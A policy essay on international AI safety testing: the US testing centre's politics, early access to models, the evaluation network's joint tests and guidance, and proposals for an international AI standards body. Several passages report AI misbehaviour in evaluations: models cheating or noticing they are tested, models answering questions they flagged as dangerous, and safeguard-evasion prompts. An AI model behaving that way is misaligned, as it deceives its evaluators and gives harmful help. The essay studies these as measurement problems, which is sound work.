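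By October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)). A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press, in the article ABC News carried, that the government could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others expected the move to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

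The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires its parties to separate the regulation of nuclear energy from its promotion. No treaty does this for AI, so a foreign government might reasonably doubt whether an American expert on a standards committee was free to report an embarrassing test result.

### Seventeen days without early access

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Politico's account in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and made it available only to a set of American organisations.

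An unnamed official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. That is a sensible precaution for a model that can find security flaws, because the first government to test it can start fixing its own systems before others do. But it meant the best-funded government testers in the world had to wait, although neither they nor the British government had done anything wrong.

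Developers could share models with the institute again after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described the change as a softer American stance on international safety work. Still, the request was part of a pattern. In July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

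Even a cooperative developer can't guarantee a foreign safety institute access to its models, because the developer's home government may object. The IAEA has a similar problem with its review missions, which need an invitation from the host country. But a reactor stays in one place for decades, so a mission that arrives a year late can still be useful. Delays matter more when testing AI models, because a few weeks can be longer than the whole period between a model's completion and its release.

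### Ways to find more expertise

One remedy is to second staff from developers. This would quickly give a committee current knowledge, but it would repeat a problem at ICAO's environment committee, where aviation and fuel company employees sit on state delegations. An engineer who expects to return to OpenAI may hesitate to support a rule that OpenAI opposes. Permanent recruits have fewer reasons to hold back, though they may still own shares in a former employer.

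Governments can also hire private evaluators. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that sells testing services and data, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale developed the test with CAISSI under a research agreement announced in February 2025, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose the subject, and Scale recruited the experts who wrote and reviewed the questions. The questions are private so that developers cannot train models on them.

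Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best scored about 67%. The models answered most questions that they had flagged as potentially dangerous. They also did not tend to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

DualChem gave the government a test that a centre with $10 million a year would have struggled to build alone. But it took 20 months from the announcement of the partnership, and Meta, which develops its own AI models, has owned 49% of Scale since 2025. A government that relies on such a partner should at least have its own staff check the questions and the scoring. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, agreed that the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions itself.

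Academics and non-profit groups have fewer commercial ties. Britain's AI testing and assurance sector, which includes companies, already supports 12,500 jobs, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. They suggest that the AI Security Institute help set requirements for testing firms, which the UK's national accreditation body could then certify. Governments could also pool staff, so that a small country could contribute two specialists to a shared team instead of building its own institute. Several national institutes already use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software.

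More staff would not help if developers refused to share their models. The EU has gone furthest towards requiring access by law. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself or through independent experts. It has been able to enforce these powers with fines since August 2026. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can also alert the AI Office to serious risks. But these powers apply to models on the EU market, so they do not guarantee access to unreleased ones.

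Britain could pass a similar law, but a developer might then delay launching its models there. The United States is in a stronger position because several leading developers are based there. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the American centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). This would make the centre more permanent but would not by itself keep the White House from influencing its findings.

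### The international network and its change of name

Ten governments and the EU agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to cooperate on AI safety science. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes followed, and first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits the word "safety", and the members made the science of testing their main task. This aim is broader and less political, because a test can measure how well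 a model writes computer code as well as whether it helps criminals.

The change may have helped keep the United States involved, since its government had already dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute. NIST (2026) wrote in February that the consensus emerging in San Diego reflected many of the American centre's efforts, and that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. American officials were open about their aims, and the network's members have not promised to set national interests aside, which ICAO's commissioners are supposed to do.

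### Three joint tests

The network has run three joint testing exercises to find out whether institutes can agree on a method. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They examined its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts instead of relying on a supplied text. Small differences in how each institute set up the tests could affect the scores, so the institutes needed to agree on the setup as well as the questions.

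Singapore led the second exercise, for the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Testers translated more than 6,000 prompts to check two downloadable models in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards. People and another AI model judged the answers. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the AI judge sometimes disagreed with the human reviewers. A country that tested a model only in English could therefore miss a weakness that affected its own citizens.

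The third exercise, later in 2025, covered AI agents, which can use software tools and carry out a series of steps. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The participants focused on problems of method and drew few conclusions about the models. The published account names participants from nine of the network's members but none from the United States.

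These exercises were useful practice, much like laboratories measuring the same sample to see whether their instruments give the same reading. None was designed to determine whether a model was safe enough to release. The first two used models that any researcher could download, so they did not show whether ten governments could get access to a secret model and examine it together.

### The best practice document of July 2026

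In February 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science set out points of agreement and open questions about testing (AI Security Institute, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*). Its members completed their first formal guidance in July, for a meeting in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who use existing tests that a computer can grade. It builds on NIST's draft guidance, so the United States strongly influenced the text even though Britain coordinated the network.

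Much of the advice is about measuring the best a model can do. A model may fail a question because the evaluator worded it badly, and a dangerous ability could then go unnoticed. Evaluators should therefore try different prompts and settings, a process called capability elicitation. But if they keep adjusting the prompts until the model does well on particular questions, the score will overstate how well it does on other questions of the same kind.

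The solution is to divide the questions into three groups. On a test with 200 questions, the evaluators look closely at a handful to see how the model behaves, use about 150 to improve the prompts, and keep the remaining 45 or so for the final score. They should not look at that last group while adjusting the prompts. The guidance treats these shares as a rule of thumb, because the number of questions matters more than the percentage.

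The example also shows why a pass mark would be hard to enforce. If the model answers 50% of 45 final questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so a rule that banned models scoring above 55% could easily treat two equally capable models differently. The guidance recommends reporting this uncertainty and running each question several times, but a regulator would also want a much longer test.

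Evaluators should keep full records of each test, including the exact version of the model and the company that hosted it, because the same model's abilities can differ materially between hosts. They should compare automatic grades with human judgements on a sample of answers, and look for signs that the model cheated or realised it was being tested. A model may suspect it is being tested without saying so, and the members accept that nobody yet has a reliable way to measure this.

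The guidance leaves out most of the tests that matter for frontier safety:

- attacks on a model's safeguards
- tests of AI agents, to which only some of the advice applies
- studies of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- experiments that measure how much a model helps a person carry out a task, compared with an internet search

It also does not cover how to design new tests or interpret results. Later publications may fill some of these gaps, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes agents as the next priority. Individual members have also published papers. Canada's institute argued for openness about test methods but not about sensitive data, such as questions on chemical weapons. The French institute advised evaluators with little money to start with cheap tests and go further only if those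 find something.

The British institute warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests could understate a model's cyber risk, and that the most informative tests may be expensive (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). The network's guidance leaves open whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice. A poorly funded institute could therefore follow all the guidance and still rate a model as less dangerous than a well-funded one would.

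The document is a standard in the loose sense that it describes a good way of doing something. Like an IAEA Safety Guide, it uses "should", but it has no equivalent of the IAEA's Safety Requirements behind it, so an evaluator that ignores the network's advice has no other requirement to meet.

### Three choices of members

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposed in 2024 that the institutes could set standards themselves or help other bodies do so. It compared three possible groups of countries by how fast they could act, how widely others would accept their standards, and how much technical knowledge they had.

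| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Countries in ISO and IEC's joint AI committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

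The paper treats these as parallel tracks. For example, the Seoul signatories might agree on a standard quickly and later submit it to ISO and IEC. In the third group, institutes would advise their national standards bodies and might send experts to working groups. The paper describes this as a possible way to make those bodies less dependent on industry.

The existing network has nearly the same members as the first group, except that Germany and Italy are not separate members and Kenya is included. Its record since 2024 does not support the high rating for speed. It took 20 months to produce one narrow, voluntary guide, about as long as ICAO usually takes to produce a standard. ISO and IEC's joint committee, which the paper rated as slow, went from 31 published standards in August 2024 to 45 in April 2026. The number of documents is a poor measure of their value for frontier AI, but a small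 membership has clearly not been enough to make the network fast.

The paper predicted one reason for this, warning that most institutes would need a broader mandate and more staff before they could set standards. The American centre has instead lost directors and stopped publishing. The paper also predicted that allies would find it easier to agree on safety thresholds, but they have published none. The dispute over British access showed that allies can have different interests even when they agree about the risks.

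The second group has not formed. China remains outside the network, and a US government that temporarily kept new models from British testers is unlikely to share them with Chinese ones. This is less of an obstacle to the kind of standard the paper discusses, since two governments can agree on how a company should report and contain an incident without showing each other any models. Leaving China out is also a growing problem, because Chinese companies make the best models that anyone can download, and a standard written without China may have little effect on those models.

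The third group has the most countries and an established procedure, and it remains the easiest to use, but the institutes would have the least control there. Their experts would be a small minority, and a text on dangerous capabilities would need support from countries that have never tested for them.

### A measurement body that others can use

No treaty or other mandate allows the network to set rules for its members, and it has no published procedure for voting on a text. Britain coordinates its work, but it lacks a permanent secretariat like the IAEA's. Most governments do not belong to the network. Its guidance does not directly become law, and no agreement requires members to adopt it or explain why they haven't, as ICAO's members must by filing a difference.

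Governments could add these things, but there is a good case for leaving the network as it is. It could develop reliable ways to measure what a model can do, while another body decided how much risk was acceptable, much as Codex divides the work between scientists and governments. The network would not need power over its members to do this, since the EU voluntarily adopted the drone risk method developed by JARUS, the aviation regulators' group.

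Limiting the network to work on tests also makes it easier for governments to stay in it. An American official can help improve a test without committing the United States to ban any model that fails it. If the network started to set limits on models, each meeting would become a negotiation over the future of a few American companies. The White House might then withdraw its experts, and the network would lose its link to the government with the most influence over those companies.

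The network's methods could still gain legal weight through other rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers' tests to be valid and reproducible, and the network's guidance gives practical advice on both. A regulator could accept tests that follow the guidance as good evidence, or a government could require them when it buys an AI system. ISO and IEC could also turn a successful guide into a formal standard.

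Politics can still influence measurement. Someone has to choose which dangers to test for and how intensively to test a model, and a country that wants lenient rules can argue for tests that its companies will pass. The scientists who advise Codex depend on companies' data but do not answer to those companies' home governments. Most of the network's experts, by contrast, are government employees, so their estimates would be easier to trust if several institutes tested the same model separately and published any disagreements.

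## Proposals for an intergovernmental body to set frontier AI safety standards

AI safety institutes can measure what a model does, but most have no power to set limits on it. Since 2023, researchers, company leaders and politicians have proposed international bodies that would set such limits. They often call such a body "an IAEA for AI", but they use the phrase for two different jobs.

### Inspection and safety standards

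The IAEA is better known for checking that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. Most states accept these checks, known as safeguards, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Inspectors count uranium and plutonium, and the IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council. Its safety standards, by contrast, are voluntary for most purposes, and its safety reviewers visit only by invitation.

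An AI version of safeguards would aim to detect companies or governments training powerful models in secret. AI safety standards would mostly apply to known developers and cover matters such as how to test a model before release. Safeguards require inspectors with access to buildings and something to count, while standards require experts who agree on good practice and national regulators who apply it.

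Most of the debate concerns inspection and weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and domestic safety regulation is only one of the four problem areas it covers. In 2023, *Governance of Superintelligence*, by three leaders of OpenAI, called for an authority that could inspect the most advanced AI projects. In September 2026, a diplomat running for UN secretary-general wanted governments to regulate AI like nuclear weapons, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026).

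A government that would not let foreign inspectors into its data centres might still accept a common rule on testing. Treating inspection and standard-setting as one job can therefore make safety standards look harder to agree on than they are.

### The International AI Organization

The most detailed early plan, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), takes aviation as its main model. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would set minimum standards and certify jurisdictions (countries or blocs with their own regulators) rather than companies or models. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft.

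National regulators would issue three kinds of licence. A company would need one for each model trained with more than a set amount of computation, such as 10^24 operations. The company itself would also need a licence, which would depend on its security and past conduct. Data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need the third kind, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The IAIO would check whether each country had such laws and could enforce them.

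Part of the plan draws on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. FATF examines countries' laws and how well they work, and publishes "grey" and "black" lists of countries with weak controls.

| Part of the IAIO plan | Existing model |
|---|---|
| Minimum standards that national regulators apply | ICAO and the IMO |
| Audits of countries instead of companies | ICAO, the IMO and FATF |
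| A check on results as well as laws | FATF, which judges countries against 11 outcomes |
| Import limits on uncertified countries | American and European limits on foreign airlines; ports that detain ships |
| Export limits on uncertified countries | Groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| A duty on certified countries to impose these limits | Parts of the IMO's system |
| A register of AI chips | The IAEA's tracking of nuclear material |

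Suppose a start-up in an uncertified country trains a model, and a Danish company builds it into accounting software. Participating countries would bar the software from their markets and refuse to export advanced chips to the start-up's country. The start-up would then have reason to press its government for better regulation, much as an airline does when foreign authorities stop accepting its country's certificates.

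The duty to impose the limits addresses a common weakness of treaties. Punishing a violator also hurts the country that does it, so each government would rather leave the job to others. If a country had to ban uncertified AI to keep its own certificate, enforcement would be the default, and governments would have to make an effort to avoid it. Trager and colleagues admit that such an agreement would be harder to launch and could collapse if a few large markets left.

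Under the plan, national regulators would normally deal with the companies, partly to protect commercial and military secrets. States with weaker AI industries might otherwise use international inspections to learn from the leaders, as scholars believe happened at the IAEA. Countries without enough experts could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them.

The plan leaves out AI built under direct state authority for military or intelligence use. The Chicago Convention similarly excludes military aircraft, but telling a fighter jet from an airliner is easier than separating military from civilian uses of one general-purpose model. A government could also move a project into its defence ministry to avoid the rules.

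The proposal called for a summit to set milestones for the new regime, and suggested that governments could agree on its structure within six months of that summit. Governments held their first AI safety summit in November 2023 but did not take up the idea.

### Other designs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, compares four kinds of institution. The first would build scientific consensus, the second would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, the third would spread access to AI, and the fourth would bring researchers together to work on safety. Trager also co-wrote the paper, and the IAIO is in effect a detailed version of the second institution. Ho and colleagues did not assume that one organisation should do everything, so their approach is closer to the division between scientists and governments at Codex.

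Seokki Cha's *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (2024) is unusual because it takes the IAEA's safety rules, rather than its weapons inspections, as its model. Cha wants common norms that reduce differences between national rules and are updated regularly as the technology changes. One of Cha's concerns is that an AI system may choose intermediate goals that conflict with what people want from it. However, the IAEA largely lets governments decide whether to adopt its standards, so a body built on this model would need another way to bring in reluctant states.

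*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes combining safety rules with inspection. National regulators would require developers to give notice of large training runs, protect their models, report large data centres and share test results. An International AI Agency, developed from the network of AI safety institutes, would harmonise these rules and check compliance. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would stop countries without certified regulation from importing the most advanced chips.

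Belfield would introduce the chip controls in stages, starting with a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique identity. Auditors would then track chips as they changed owners and check a random sample. Later, they might send chips a coded challenge. A chip that did not respond in time might be in use for an unreported training run, but the auditor would not see what it was computing.

The IAIO plan relies largely on import limits on AI products, though export limits on chips could be added. Belfield's plan relies mainly on restricting chips, which customs officers can stop more easily than software downloads. But Belfield's agency would also have to promote AI research and spread its benefits, so it could face the same conflict of interest as the IAEA.

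### Software is harder to count than uranium

According to Hatz, critics of the nuclear comparison point out that AI is digital, hard to detect and useful in almost every industry. Anyone with a model's weights can copy them, and running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so inspectors could account for every large data centre and still miss a stolen model on a rented server.

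Belfield replies that training a frontier model requires a lot of physical infrastructure. The largest training run that might be possible in 2030 could need a data centre with five gigawatts of power and tens of millions of chips. Many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each good the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. By this argument, chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear equipment.

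The reply works for the largest new training runs. It is much weaker for existing models, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would undermine it. The objection also matters less for safety standards than for inspection. ICAO can write useful rules for airlines without finding hidden aircraft, and a testing standard could similarly improve the conduct of the few companies whose models most people use.

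### Disagreement about the risk

Governments could agree that nuclear fallout was dangerous before they agreed on how to prevent it, but there is no such agreement about the dangers of advanced AI. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

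Scientific understanding of AI is also limited. In June 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI warned of possible "catastrophic harm" but found that the technology was advancing faster than the science, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. A committee that wrote detailed limits now could easily choose the wrong ones and give them undeserved authority.

An intergovernmental body could begin with a narrow list of dangers, such as help with biological weapons or serious cyber-attacks. Governments can disagree about whether AI will ever escape human control and still want to know whether a model can guide a terrorist through a laboratory procedure. They can also require a test before they agree on what score is too high. The IAEA's draft guide on new reactors takes a similar approach by giving designers ways to find and reduce unknowns.

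This would not settle the hardest decisions. Codex members split almost evenly over ractopamine despite having a respected scientific committee and a precise estimate for the drug. Trager and colleagues sensibly make their plan conditional on enough agreement about minimum standards, but they leave open what to do if that agreement never comes.

### Rivalry between the United States and China

The nuclear precedent for such a body is discouraging. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 study Hatz discusses, conclude that an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead will not look fair to its rivals. In their view, the NPT became possible only after the superpowers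 were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

China could easily see chip restrictions as a new Baruch Plan. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by a mainly Chinese group, lists export controls and "technological blockades" among the obstacles to cooperation and calls for a framework centred on the United Nations. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who co-led the programme behind that report, also co-authored the IAIO proposal, so at least some researchers can work on both sides of this dispute.

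Trager and colleagues accept that the great powers shared more interests in nuclear power and aviation than they do in AI. They are therefore unsure whether the IAIO should belong to the UN, and suggest that a smaller group of countries might start without the others. Aviation offers some support for this, since the Soviet Union did not join ICAO until 1970, more than 20 years after ICAO began work, when its standards were already well established.

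Starting without China would be a bigger problem in AI than in nuclear power or aviation, because anyone can download the best Chinese models. Even so, it would be better to agree on a standard that China could later accept than to design one to hurt Chinese companies. China is more likely to accept rules on testing and incident reports than inspections.

### Whether harm and market access would move governments

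After Chernobyl, other countries could measure the fallout on their own soil and knew which reactor it came from. Harm from AI is usually harder to trace. If criminals use a model to attack hospitals, investigators may never learn which model they used or which regulator should have demanded better safeguards. Governments therefore have less reason to blame a particular country and insist on changes there.

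A large, traceable AI disaster could change this quickly, but probably not in the way supporters of strict rules hope. Within months of Chernobyl, governments agreed to warn and help each other, but even after Fukushima they could not agree on a binding duty to upgrade old reactors. AI incident reporting would be a similarly easy first step, because it is a small burden on a developer compared with cancelling a model.

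Market access looks more powerful at first. The EU can already fine developers that break its rules on general-purpose models, and a company with many European customers has a strong reason to comply. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties had failed to achieve their aims but those linked to trade or finance did better.

Market pressure in aviation works mainly on smaller countries. In AI, however, the leading developers are in the United States and China, and most other countries are their customers. A country that shut out American models would deprive its hospitals, banks and software companies of tools they use every day.

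Certifying whole jurisdictions makes standards harder to enforce. If the United States failed an audit by the proposed International AI Organization (IAIO), other members would have to reject every American model, including those of careful developers. Few governments would do so. The EU's list of banned airlines can name a single company, and an AI body might do the same. A bloc of large customers such as the EU, India and Japan could then credibly threaten to refuse one company's new model until it passed a test.

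Border controls also work poorly for some AI products. An inspector can check an aircraft's registration number and certificate, but code may carry no trace of the model that wrote it. Trager and colleagues mention certified timber, whose sellers keep records at every stage because legal and illegal wood look the same. Software companies could keep similar records of the models they use. Honest companies would do so, but others could easily hide their use of a downloaded model.

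### A testing rule that arrives too late

The time existing bodies take to set standards shows how serious the problem of slow procedure is. A hypothetical rule might require extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 50% on a named test of dangerous biological knowledge. If work on the rule began on 1 July 2025, when the best model scored about 5%, the limit would seem far away.

Suppose progress on this test matches progress on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the problems had become too easy for scores to distinguish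 between the best models.

| Procedure | Stage in September 2026 | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Safety Requirement, with a year of drafting | Experts are still writing the first draft | Publication in February 2029 |
| ICAO standard | States are about to comment on a draft | Adoption in July 2027; states start to apply it in early 2028 |
| ISO and IEC standard | The committee is probably still working on its draft | Final vote by July 2028, or a year later with an extension |

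The IAEA date assumes the standard goes through all 14 steps in their minimum times. The ICAO dates are based on its usual two years and the roughly eight months before states had to apply a recent amendment. ISO and IEC could be much faster if the experts agreed on a text at once, because their ballots and comment periods take only nine months.

In all three cases, the test would probably be useless for comparing the best models by the time the rule applied to any of them. The rule would still require safeguards for every model above 50%, but it could not identify the models that needed stronger protection, and cheap models might soon exceed the limit too. National adoption would take more time, as it did for cockpit recorders in the United States.

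FrontierMath does not measure how dangerous a model is, and a biological test might remain useful for longer. The two FrontierMath scores also come from different versions of the tier. But even if progress on the biological test were half as fast as on FrontierMath, the best model would pass 50% about 14 months after work began, before any of the three bodies was likely to finish.

### A lasting requirement with annexes that change quickly

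The committee's mistake in this example was to put a specific test and score into a text that takes years to change. The proposals for an AI body contain similar numbers. In 2023, Trager and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10^24 operations. A year later, Belfield described 10^26, a hundred times as much, as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. They all expected such thresholds to change.

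A better version would separate what governments want from how developers show it:

| Layer | Content | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Developers shall test each frontier model for listed dangers before release, and an independent evaluator shall check the results | A vote of all member governments, perhaps once a decade |
| Technical annex | Accepted tests, scores that trigger safeguards, and computation thresholds | An expert committee proposes a change, which takes effect unless a third of members object within 60 days |
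| Confidential material | The test questions and answers | Government testers replace them as needed |

The requirement should also cover cases where models approach the maximum score on a test and no harder test is ready. The developer must then assume that its model has the dangerous ability and protect it accordingly. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the IAEA's design rules do for unproven reactor technology, and gives companies a reason to help produce better tests.

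In the same example, the annex might require a new test once the best score reaches 60%. If scores rose steadily from 5% to 97.6% over 14 months, they would pass 60% in March 2026. The committee could take a month to propose one, wait two months for objections and give developers a month's notice. The new test would apply from July, when the best score on the old one would be about 86%. Real scores jump when a company finishes a new model, so the margin could be smaller.

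This timetable works only if the replacement test already exists. DualChem, the American government's chemistry test, took 20 months to develop. If each test remains useful for about 14 months, the body would need at least two in development at any time. That would require permanent staff and money, which the network of safety institutes lacks.

ICAO used parts of this design for its limits on power banks, as did the EU for its drone guidance. The annex needs its own short procedure because a lower tier is not enough by itself. IAEA Safety Guides, for example, take almost as long as the higher-tier Safety Requirements.

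The drawback is that the annex would determine most of how strict the rules are. A requirement to test a model places little constraint on a company until somebody chooses the test and the passing score, so lobbyists would soon focus on the annex. Governments might also attack the procedure when a change threatened an important company, as the United States did at the IMO over shipping emissions. The body could reduce these risks by publishing each member's position and requiring a full vote on any change that weakens a limit. Other changes could still go through the fast procedure.

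### The diplomacy of 2026

Governments discussed AI far more in 2026 than when these proposals first appeared. At the UN General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, but GDN Online reported that the meeting was not meant to produce a treaty.

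On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that the suggested starting point was agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

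The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that aviation and nuclear energy had earned trust because "we acted to hold their makers to account" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). National regulators do most of that work. Neither the IAEA nor ICAO licenses manufacturers, so an international AI framework would still depend on governments willing to regulate their own companies.

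A year is too short for any of the three procedures in the example, but governments could agree on a brief text that left the tests to later annexes. They would have to do so under a new secretary-general because Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call includes companies alongside governments,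 which makes it closer to a consensus body than to the IAEA.

Britain wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office, says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but it has no permanent secretariat to maintain a testing standard. A compact that went beyond principles would have to give that work to another body.

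China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and Chinese officials present it as a contribution to global governance. Guterres argued at China's main AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that a handful of countries or companies should not govern AI (UN News' *Guterres* (2026)). China's proposal may appeal to countries that want access to AI as well as protection from it. But if American allies stayed out, there could be two sets of standards, each written largely by one leading power and its partners.

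American support for any binding scheme looks doubtful. In September, technology executives convened by President Donald Trump signed an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times. The same month, Guterres warned that voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem if they were isolated and unverifiable (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

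Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, is sceptical too. In July the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported that he opposed global control of AI, though his own words were milder: "I am not a great supporter of what some call AI governance." He doubted that anyone could combine developments in Russia, China and the United States and claim to govern them all. But he also called for a practical approach with some common criteria, and for work with leading companies to secure minimum guarantees, as the IAEA does with Russia's nuclear company Rosatom. Common criteria and minimum guarantees are much of what a safety standard provides, so his objections apply more to a world regulator for AI than to an international standard.
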